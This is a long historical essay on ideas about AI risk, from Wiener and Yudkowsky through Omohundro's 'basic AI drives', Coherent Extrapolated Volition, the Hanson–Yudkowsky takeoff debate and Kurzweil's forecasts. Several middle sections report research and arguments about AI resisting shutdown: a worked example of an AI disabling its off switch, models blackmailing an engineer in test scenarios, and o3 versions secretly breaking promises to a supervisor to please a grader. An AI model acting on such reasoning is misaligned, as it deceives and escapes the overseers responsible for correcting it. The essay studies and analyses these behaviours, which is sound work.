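Both groups thought that machines could surpass people and that the result might be extinction. Wiener had already traced the danger to the purpose that people give a machine, as the singularitarians later did. His bottle factory goes wrong in the same way as the Riemann machine, with a smaller loss. Yudkowsky in effect accepted Samuel's reply to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own, but still reached Wiener's conclusion.

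Yudkowsky added an explanation of why people find revolt so plausible when there is so little reason to expect it. He also dropped one of Wiener's precautions. Wiener worried most about machines that people could not interrupt, which suggests keeping the power to interrupt them. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to outgrow any such power, so he relied on getting the goals right.

### How conflict returns without resentment

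In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives", which became the standard account of how a machine with ordinary goals could end up fighting people. He argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to improve itself, to stop others from changing its goals, to protect itself and to acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something specifically counteracts them. His example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. Without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

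A small calculation shows the logic. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of proving a theorem if it keeps running and no chance if its operators switch it off first, which they will do with a probability of 20%. Its chance of success is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 0.90. An AI that wants only the proof will therefore disable the switch, although it feels no fear and has nothing against its operators.

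In 2001, Yudkowsky noted that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to increase its own power and keep its goals unchanged. He called these aims "convergent subgoals". Such an AI might also break up human bodies to make computers, even for a tiny gain, because nothing in its goals would count against it. But he did not consider convergent subgoals a "killer problem", since a subgoal serves the AI's goals and cannot override them. For example, if an AI also wants its operators to be able to stop it, disabling its off switch would sacrifice something it values, so it may leave the switch alone.

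Omohundro would not have disputed that, since he accepted that designers could counteract the drives. His argument mainly shows how much depends on their success. If they leave something out of the AI's goals, the machine will have a reason to use it up rather than just neglect it. The evolutionary argument therefore removes the motive for revolt, but a machine could still resist its owners, deceive them and take what they have.

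Whether an AI would harm humans out of resentment or in pursuit of a goal affects how people should prepare. Better treatment or freedom might placate a servant who hates his master, but neither would stop a machine that needs the solar system's matter to work on a proof. However, Omohundro's reasoning applies most clearly to an AI that consistently chooses whatever best serves a stable goal, and real systems may be much less consistent.

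### Machines that learn from human stories

The claim that complex adaptations do not appear in source code assumed that programmers would more or less write the AI's mind. Yudkowsky said his theory was not based on neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks that learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. Their makers then train them further to act as assistants. Nobody programs these models to retaliate, but their training text contains many descriptions of people who do, along with a century of stories about robot uprisings.

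A footnote in *Creating Friendly AI* comes close to the problem of an AI imitating human resentment. Yudkowsky thought it a "genuine possibility" that a fairly stupid AI would get the idea of punching back from human literature. He added that it might just as well strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more. He assumed that an AI able to do serious damage would have outgrown such imitation. Copying a resentful character is different from having evolved to feel resentment, but it may do as much harm if the AI has access to somebody's email.

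In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes typical reasoning from such a test. The model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests and that it could not do so if it were decommissioned. It decides to use what it knows about an affair that an employee named Kyle is having. The reasoning is very nearly Omohundro's argument and expresses no grievance against Kyle.

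Anthropic publicly gave a different explanation, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Some evidence supports this. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a related scenario, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, and found that it behaved much worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The name should make no difference to a machine that simply reasons from its goal. The researchers think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as it predicts an AI in such a story would.

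They tried to change that expectation by training a model on documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that stories can help, but not that hostile stories caused the trouble, because a remedy may work whatever the cause was. Testing the cause would require training otherwise similar models on different amounts of text about bad AI.

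Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text mixed with about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction. AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and made it choose between a good action and a bad one that would gain it something, such as power or survival. They had written documents to match only some of these situations.

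| Training text | Bad choices, situations with matching documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI clearly affects its answers, but the case against hostile stories in particular is much weaker. A model choosing at random would be wrong half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing, and the extra hostile documents made no difference in situations they did not match. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed safety research and ordinary commentary as well as fiction, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Only adding good examples had a large effect.

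Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples still made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model given extra hostile documents now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added hostile documents only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm survived. They were able to do only one full training run for each kind of text, and multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

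The evidence therefore weakens Yudkowsky's premise, but it doesn't show that the writers who predicted a revolt were right. An AI can acquire something like human motives from human text, but nobody has shown that stories about robot uprisings make a finished model rebel.

Yudkowsky also advised giving a machine the thinking behind a wish and not just the wish, and a similar approach has worked fairly well in training Claude. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on thousands of examples in which an AI declines to do something unethical, and its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They obtained a similar improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas.

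Anthropic says that its later models never blackmail anyone in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the models may still do harm in untested situations. Anthropic has since published further failures, but its researchers found them by deliberately searching, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky expected harm to come from wrong goals, and he mostly imagined programmers choosing them. Current training methods can produce a wrong goal that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The developers want the model to learn to do the tasks properly, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader scores correctly.

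In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run. In one test, a late version answered 4 when the user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data showed that a grader rewarded even ones.

Such tests are unreliable, because a model that reads about a grader may suspect a trap and behave well for that reason. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before testing it. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain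 tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The measure was the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{promises broken when the grader wants completion} - \text{promises broken when the grader wants honesty}.$$

The gap was 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an early version of o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

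The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The model had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

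Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one known party. It usually identified the right party but often failed for the model that was supposed to please users. They also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. On one choice of style, that model's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

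These results may not generalise far. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so they differed from the product OpenAI released. All the tasks involved programming or something close to it, and the upward trend was weaker in some of them. The invented documents may also have favoured one side without the researchers noticing.

Still, this is a good example of harm without revolt. A model that says it will not use a tool and then secretly uses it deceives one overseer to satisfy another, even though it looks like a traitor. It resembles Wiener's war machine, which wins on points while the country is destroyed. It also resembles the AI that Yudkowsky thought selection by tests might produce, except that the model's goal is to get the score rather than to solve the problem.

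The experiment cannot show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to its goals. A model of the second kind would be closer to the secret rebel of fiction, even if it resented nobody. Both kinds would behave well whenever they thought good behaviour earned reward, so developers cannot confirm unity of will by watching what a model does. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to be paranoid about mistakes without treating the AI as an opponent, but Højmark and colleagues could find this mistake only by planting false beliefs in the model and keeping it from recognising the test.

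## From haste to caution inside the movement, 2001 to 2010

When *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001, Yudkowsky still wanted the Singularity Institute to start programming a seed AI as soon as it had the money. Two years later he thought that anyone who built one without a far better theory, himself included, would probably kill everybody. He described the change in a series of blog posts in September 2008, most of which the website Read the Sequences has reprinted. He writes about his younger selves in the third person ("Eliezer1997") and criticizes them harshly.

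This is his own account, written up to twelve years after the events, and he told it to persuade other AI developers to stop as he had. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he warned that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure what had happened in which year. But many of his old messages survive, so readers can check some of the story.

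### Why he expected a superintelligence to be moral

Yudkowsky's parents used to tell him that experience and wisdom mattered more than intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls concluding that people who said such things did not understand intelligence. So when somebody asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, it seemed obvious to him that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". His reasons were that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody could explain the benefits of cooperation to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example suggests that ethics requires some intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough.

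He was also suspicious of anyone who talked about the risks of technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he traces this to a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that he read at nine. He came to see history as a struggle between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccines and anaesthetics. His first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear bomb, and by the end of the argument he realized that human survival was at stake. He kept his plan, but his reason for it was now that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology.

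By 1997 he also had an argument for building a superintelligence that he thought nobody could escape, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let $p$ be the probability that life has a meaning, and $D$ the difference that building a superintelligence makes if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero and the choice makes no difference. The expected gain from building is therefore

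$$p \times D + (1 - p) \times 0 = pD.$$

Whether the gain is positive depends only on $D$, however small $p$ is. On this argument, people should act as if life has a meaning, and since they have never agreed on what it is, they should build a machine that can find out. By the same reasoning, anyone who objected that the machine would exterminate humanity was saying either that extermination was right or that nothing was, in which case they had no grounds for objecting.

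The mistake is to assign human lives zero value if no argument could make every possible mind care about them. People would still care whether they lived. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had confused what is right with whatever would compel any mind that understood it.

### A doubt about a donor

In 2000 it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By his own argument he could ignore them, as he explains in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. But they would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival, and he hated the thought of anyone fighting over the singularity. He thought especially of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and presumably did not want to die even if life was meaningless. Yudkowsky felt that a donor should get what he believed he was paying for. He therefore began designing Friendly AI as a backup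 plan, a morality to fall back on if superintelligences did not discover one for themselves.

Working on a backup plan forced Yudkowsky to ask how a programmer could put a goal into code, a question he had previously left to the superintelligence. But having a backup let him change his mind very slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he describes admitting a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and each time repairing his original plan instead of dropping it. He gave up the open-source project but kept repeating his old arguments against banning technology and saying that time was running out.

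### The idea that changed his mind

In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote a long paper about how natural selection produced human intelligence. One reader, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's ideas for an AI stayed suspiciously close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard for people to build.

He says an unfinished science-fiction story finally changed his view. Its plot involved a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen, although it was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. This gave him a third example, after human intelligence and natural selection, of something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called any such thing an optimization process.

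This gave Yudkowsky a way to think about an AI without imagining a person inside it. The AI has a model that predicts where each action will lead, and a utility function, which is a rule for scoring the results. It takes the action with the best predicted score. If the rule counts paperclips, the AI will make paperclips as skilfully as it would cure diseases under a different rule, without ever evaluating whether paperclips matter. Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

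In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realization to late 2002. Until then he had argued that his project was the best available. Now he saw that even the best available project could kill everyone, or, as he put it, that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He decided he had to say that he was not ready to write code, which he found hard because AI developers respect people who have a program, or at least a company that is about to write one. He would go ahead only when he positively knew that it was safe.

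The idea of an optimization process supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, but not that a machine would turn out deadly even if its builders tried to make it kind. For that, Yudkowsky relied on the further claim that people could live with only a tiny fraction of possible goals, and that even a goal that was almost right would be fatal. His critics mostly attacked this claim, or the assumption that nobody would get a second try.

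### What the older documents show

The dates are fairly well supported. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a LessWrong page by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the final change to 2003 instead of late 2002. It had certainly happened by May 2003, when Yudkowsky told a mailing list that his theory of Friendly AI was "confessedly incomplete". He also said that people with enough computing power might destroy the world by producing an AI they did not understand. In 2004 he wrote that he had made a huge mistake about morality at sixteen and had not admitted the problem until he was twenty. Those ages fit the dates 1996 and 2000.

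The older documents fit less well with what he says he used to believe. According to the 2008 posts, he had assumed before 2000 that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. But in September 1998 he had written that superintelligences might take people apart for their atoms, and that he would want to build one anyway. Also according to the posts, in 2001 he did not know whether a superintelligence could really spend its powers on something as pointless as paperclips, yet *Creating Friendly AI* had already described one that dismantles the solar system to prove a theorem. So in 2002 he probably came to think that a danger he had already described was the normal result of building an AI, and changed his plans because of it.

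### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If an AI will pursue whatever goal it has, somebody must decide what that goal should be. Yudkowsky did not consider this the hardest problem, because he expected most careless builders to kill everyone before their choice of values mattered. But he felt obliged to explain what he would do if he solved the technical problems, and did so in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

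Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would have chosen with that knowledge.

Under the proposal, an AI would predict what the whole human species would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Suppose that Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. If the AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody, it would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

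For each prediction, the AI would also estimate how uncertain it is ("spread"), how far the person's wishes contradict one another ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now ("distance"). The AI would act where people's predicted wishes agreed strongly and clearly, so a mild, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

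Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to stop something than to start it. He imagined that people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. That might justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. He thought the AI should call a programmer or shut down if human wishes proved too chaotic to predict.

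Yudkowsky meant the AI's first calculation only as a way of asking people what kind of system they would want, so the AI would not have to govern forever. People might want a different AI, a constitution, or no such machine at all. In the last case, the AI would switch itself off.

Yudkowsky thought a fixed list of values would fail even if its writers meant well. People can interpret a commandment because they share a psychology, but a machine would have only the words. A list would also leave things out. Suppose human beings have 245 separate drives and the programmers copy only ten. The AI will then sacrifice the other 235 whenever doing so serves the ten. Williamson's robots, which protect people from every risk and take away their freedom, illustrate the result. And a list would preserve its writers' moral mistakes. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans could still remember when black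 passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and he expected later generations to be just as shocked by something that seems normal now.

As in 1996, Yudkowsky still wanted a greater mind to answer the question that people could not, but it would now predict what people would decide instead of looking for a truth that binds every mind. This prediction would be very hard to check, because if an AI tells you that you would agree with it after ten years of study, you have nothing to compare its claim with. Yudkowsky thought nobody should act on such a prediction about a friend, because people guess badly at what others would want and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. He hoped that an AI would have neither fault.

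The programmers would also keep a good deal of power, because they would have to define what counts as knowing more or as agreement. Yudkowsky conceded that different definitions might lead to different final answers. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but he complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete two days after writing it and said he might scrap the idea in 2005, but in 2008 he was still referring readers to it.

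### SL4 and the smiling faces

Many of these arguments took place on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks (risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects). The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale ranking ideas about the future by how alarming most people would find them. Yudkowsky had banned philosophy on his earlier list for singularitarians, but SL4 members argued at length about what an AI should value and whether one another's designs would kill everybody.

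Bill Hibbard brought his criticisms of the institute there in May 2003. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about regulation and about who would control the AIs. Hibbard expected the dangerous ones to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organizations, and to form close relationships with huge numbers of people. He thought corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would want political and military power. Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anybody who understood minds well enough to control a superintelligence would not use it for something so petty, and that anybody else who tried would destroy the world, including himself.

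That reply works only if an AI is either uncontrollable or controlled by someone wise. Hibbard's forecast better fits the AIs built so far, which large companies run in very expensive data centres and train to serve the companies' commercial purposes. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer on the list, thought the disagreement between Hibbard and Yudkowsky depended mainly on whether one AI would leap ahead after a radical insight or people would approach true AI gradually.

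Yudkowsky and Hibbard quarrelled again over a proposal Hibbard had published in 2001. Hibbard wanted superintelligent machines to value human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky used this as an example of technical failure in a 2006 draft book chapter, arguing that an AI that values smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared it to an often-told, possibly untrue story in which researchers trained a US Army neural network to recognize photographs of camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

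In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, and that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one particular algorithm. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize happiness better than people do, so a tiny picture would not fool it. He also accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason", a remark that Yudkowsky quoted back at him in *Magical Categories* (2008).

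Yudkowsky answered that the problem affected this kind of training in general, and that Hibbard could not escape it by appealing to an unspecified better algorithm. The examples that programmers show an AI may fit several rules equally well, including "make people happy" and "produce this shape". His concern was that an AI that learned the second rule could know that the pictures were not happy people and still try to make more of them. Hibbard was right, though, that one neural network's failure does not prove that every learning system will learn the wrong rule.

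Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his proposal was unsafe for another reason. Even an AI that recognized satisfaction perfectly could increase its reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiling faces but called it moot. The flaw he admitted is more instructive than the one alleged in that argument, because better recognition would not correct it. That December he became a research associate of the institute he had criticized, according to his page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

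### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, challenged the new strategy in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky meant to solve the Friendly AI problem completely before building a powerful AI. Legg thought someone working without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved safety before building would probably lose the race, and its work would make no difference.

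Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were not separate. Making an AI do the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI", so research on Friendliness was AI research that avoided the unstable designs. He had already noticed basic problems that looked deadly to him, and other developers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought people who kept watching their rivals and the clock would never see what the problem required. Another commenter remarked that if Legg was right, "then we're all doomed". Yudkowsky's reply explains why he wanted to work slowly, but it does not answer Legg's point about losing.

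Legg said he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would, so people should make the first powerful AI as safe as they could. Some invented numbers show what divided him from Yudkowsky's supporters. Suppose that a rival's careless AI gives humanity a 10% chance of survival. A very careful project would raise that to 90% but has only a 5% chance of finishing first. The overall chance is

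$$0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.14.$$

A faster project takes some precautions, which give a 50% chance of survival, and has a 40% chance of finishing first:

$$0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.10 = 0.26.$$

Legg's policy is clearly better here. But if partial precautions raise the chance of survival only from 10% to 11%, the faster project raises the overall chance to 10.4%, and the slower one is better despite its poor odds of winning. Vladimir Nesov, who took Yudkowsky's side, believed something like this. He called safety a very small target that a project misses completely if its aim is slightly off. But he did not insist on certainty. He thought that if someone really knew a design had a 1% chance of working and disaster was otherwise 99.9% likely, they should use it.

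Nesov also suggested that the careful group might avoid the choice by persuading the likely winner that the danger was real, and then working on safety for that project instead. That would require the leading developers to listen and to have time to stop.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a sudden takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the singularity on the Extropians' list ten years before they resumed the argument on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. They agreed that machine intelligence would be enormously important, but disagreed about whether a single AI might go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson thought this less than 1% likely and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

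Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the improvements secret until it can undercut every other industry and in effect take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then described a real attempt by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It had a huge head start in one of the most powerful technologies of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

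Hanson drew much the same lesson as in 1998, that progress needs many small insights, and added that these usually accumulate across a large community. He listed conditions that would help one competitor leave the others behind, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later ones easier. Leaked information, shared standards and trade have the opposite effect. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained an advantage but did not eliminate everyone else, and Hanson thought this was mainly because their knowledge leaked.

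Yudkowsky accepted the list and added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own machinery. This was his old point that an AI can rewrite itself, whereas Engelbart's tools left his engineers' brains unchanged. He thought this difference was why Engelbart had failed to take over the world while human brains had succeeded. But humans had modern brains for a very long time before they dominated the planet, and they needed a great deal of accumulated knowledge to do it, so the example partly supports Hanson.

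Much of the case for caution depends on this dispute. If one AI can leap ahead of everyone, its builders get only one attempt and need a correct theory beforehand. If many AIs improve together, people can learn from early, small failures. Since 2008 several companies have stayed fairly close to one another, as Hanson would have expected. But people have done most of the research so far, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AIs do it.

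Hanson also disliked how belief in a sudden takeover encourages people to see everyone else as an enemy to beat. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky protested that it was unfair to describe his plans as total war on the rest of humanity. He called himself strongly individualistic and said his most painful memories were of people who had thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

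### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

By 2010 Goertzel had worked with the institute and was still trying to build a general AI himself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), he accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the much stronger claim that building advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself. In his version, an AI without such a design would probably have a hard takeoff, and would then probably be like the great majority of possible minds, which have no interest in keeping people alive.

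Goertzel rejected the premises. He argued that developers do not choose a mind at random from all possible minds, and he meant to build one deliberately and teach it among people. He doubted that human values were so fragile that a slightly imperfect copy would be worthless. He also expected AI to progress gradually until it was obviously as intelligent as a clever person, which would give researchers time to study simpler systems, such as artificial toddlers, and learn how to make later ones ethical.

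His point about random minds is a good one, because the number of bad designs that could exist is weak evidence of which designs people will choose. But Hibbard chose his design deliberately, to make people happy, and later concluded that his machine would have altered them instead. Experiments with early systems would catch such an error only if it appeared in those systems.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Yudkowsky had been asking for somewhat less than a full proof of safety. When Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, asked him in 2008 whether a human could ever be 100% certain of a design, he said that he was not looking for certainty. He wanted a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI would start out with that property, assuming its chips worked correctly. He also wanted a theory of what would happen when the AI modified itself.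 Such a proof might rule out many programming errors, but it could not show that people would be glad to live under an AI that met the definition.

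## Kurzweil, the Singularity Summits and the charge of religion, 2005 to 2013

Few people outside the mailing lists and blogs heard that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Most of the public learned about the singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had led development of the first software that could read print in almost any typeface. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted a period of technical change so rapid that it would irreversibly transform human life, mostly for the better. For several years he and the Singularity Institute used the same term and shared a conference, although they disagreed about whether anyone had to act to make the singularity go well.

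### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) that evolution accelerates through feedback, because it uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. Complex cells appeared about two billion years after life began, while the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. He sees technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and expects the same process to merge people with their machines and eventually fill the universe with intelligence.

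He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the unit is a year of progress at the speed of 2000, the twenty-first century will contain

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{10}-1\right) \approx 14{,}800$$

such years. Kurzweil's own figure is about 20,000, or roughly a thousand times as much progress as in the whole twentieth century. He thought most forecasters missed this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In 1990, for example, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. It took thirteen.

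In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) applied the same reasoning to AI. He put the computing power of a human brain at 10 quadrillion ($10^{16}$) calculations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2020. He thought researchers would find the software by scanning the brain and working out how each region operates, and that they would finish this work by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

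Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to get from human level to superintelligence in days or less, whereas Kurzweil expected this to take sixteen years. Kurzweil agreed that machines would redesign themselves, but he thought this would only keep the existing trend going once people became too slow to sustain it.

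He also expected people to become part of the new intelligence. Robots the size of blood cells would repair the body, reverse ageing and connect the brain to computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so by the 2030s most human thinking would be artificial.

### What a trend line can show

Kurzweil wrote that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth starts to look explosive. But an exponential curve has no such point, and people at any date can draw a graph that puts them at the knee. If something doubles every year, a graph of ten years looks almost flat until about year seven. On a graph of twenty years, the bend appears at about year seventeen and the first decade looks flat.

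Kurzweil's story about lily pads works better. The pads double every few days, and when they cover less than 1% of a lake, they are only seven doublings from covering all of it and killing the fish. The size of the lake sets a real deadline. In the argument about AI, the brain's computing power corresponds to the size of the lake, so the argument depends heavily on whether that much power is nearly enough to build a mind.

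Kurzweil also plotted great events, from the origin of life to the Web, by how long ago each happened and how soon the next followed. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards the present. Part of this pattern comes from how such lists are made. The next event must already have happened, so something that occurred a thousand years ago cannot be followed by a gap of a million years. People also know more about recent centuries and list more events from them. Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists show the same acceleration. That makes a bias peculiar to him unlikely, but all fifteen were compiled at about the same date, so they could share the same biases.

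The physicist Theodore Modis had combined these lists into the milestones Kurzweil used, but he rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis thinks that real growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If so, something that has reached the apparent knee of the curve will grow only by another factor of about a hundred. Kurzweil accepted that each technology levels off, but argued that another then takes over. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes when engineers could no longer shrink the tubes, and he counted the chips described by Moore's law as the fifth such technology in computing. He calculated that physics would allow a two-pound computer 10 quadrillion times as powerful as all human brains together. That limit leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers will find each new technology on time.

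Others doubted that hardware was the main problem. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, the week of that year's Singularity Summit in New York, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science.

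Kurzweil had already answered in 2005 that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confused data with insight, since data about the brain might grow exponentially while understanding grew much more slowly. Linden has been right about the brain so far. But AI developers went ahead without that understanding and trained neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on huge amounts of human writing. This approach is closest to Allen's third route, and it worked much sooner than he expected.

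### The dates from December 2026

Kurzweil has kept to his predicted dates. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expects people to "extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic, describes him as even more confident than in 2005. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

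| Forecast in 2005 | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer as powerful as a brain, by his estimate | About 2010 | Japan's K computer reached this speed in 2011 |
| The same power for $1,000 | 2020 | A $700 graphics card of 2020 was about 300 times slower |
| Medicine that overcomes most major diseases and greatly slows ageing | 2010s | Not achieved |
| Working models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Not achieved |
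| Tabletop machines that make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Not achieved |
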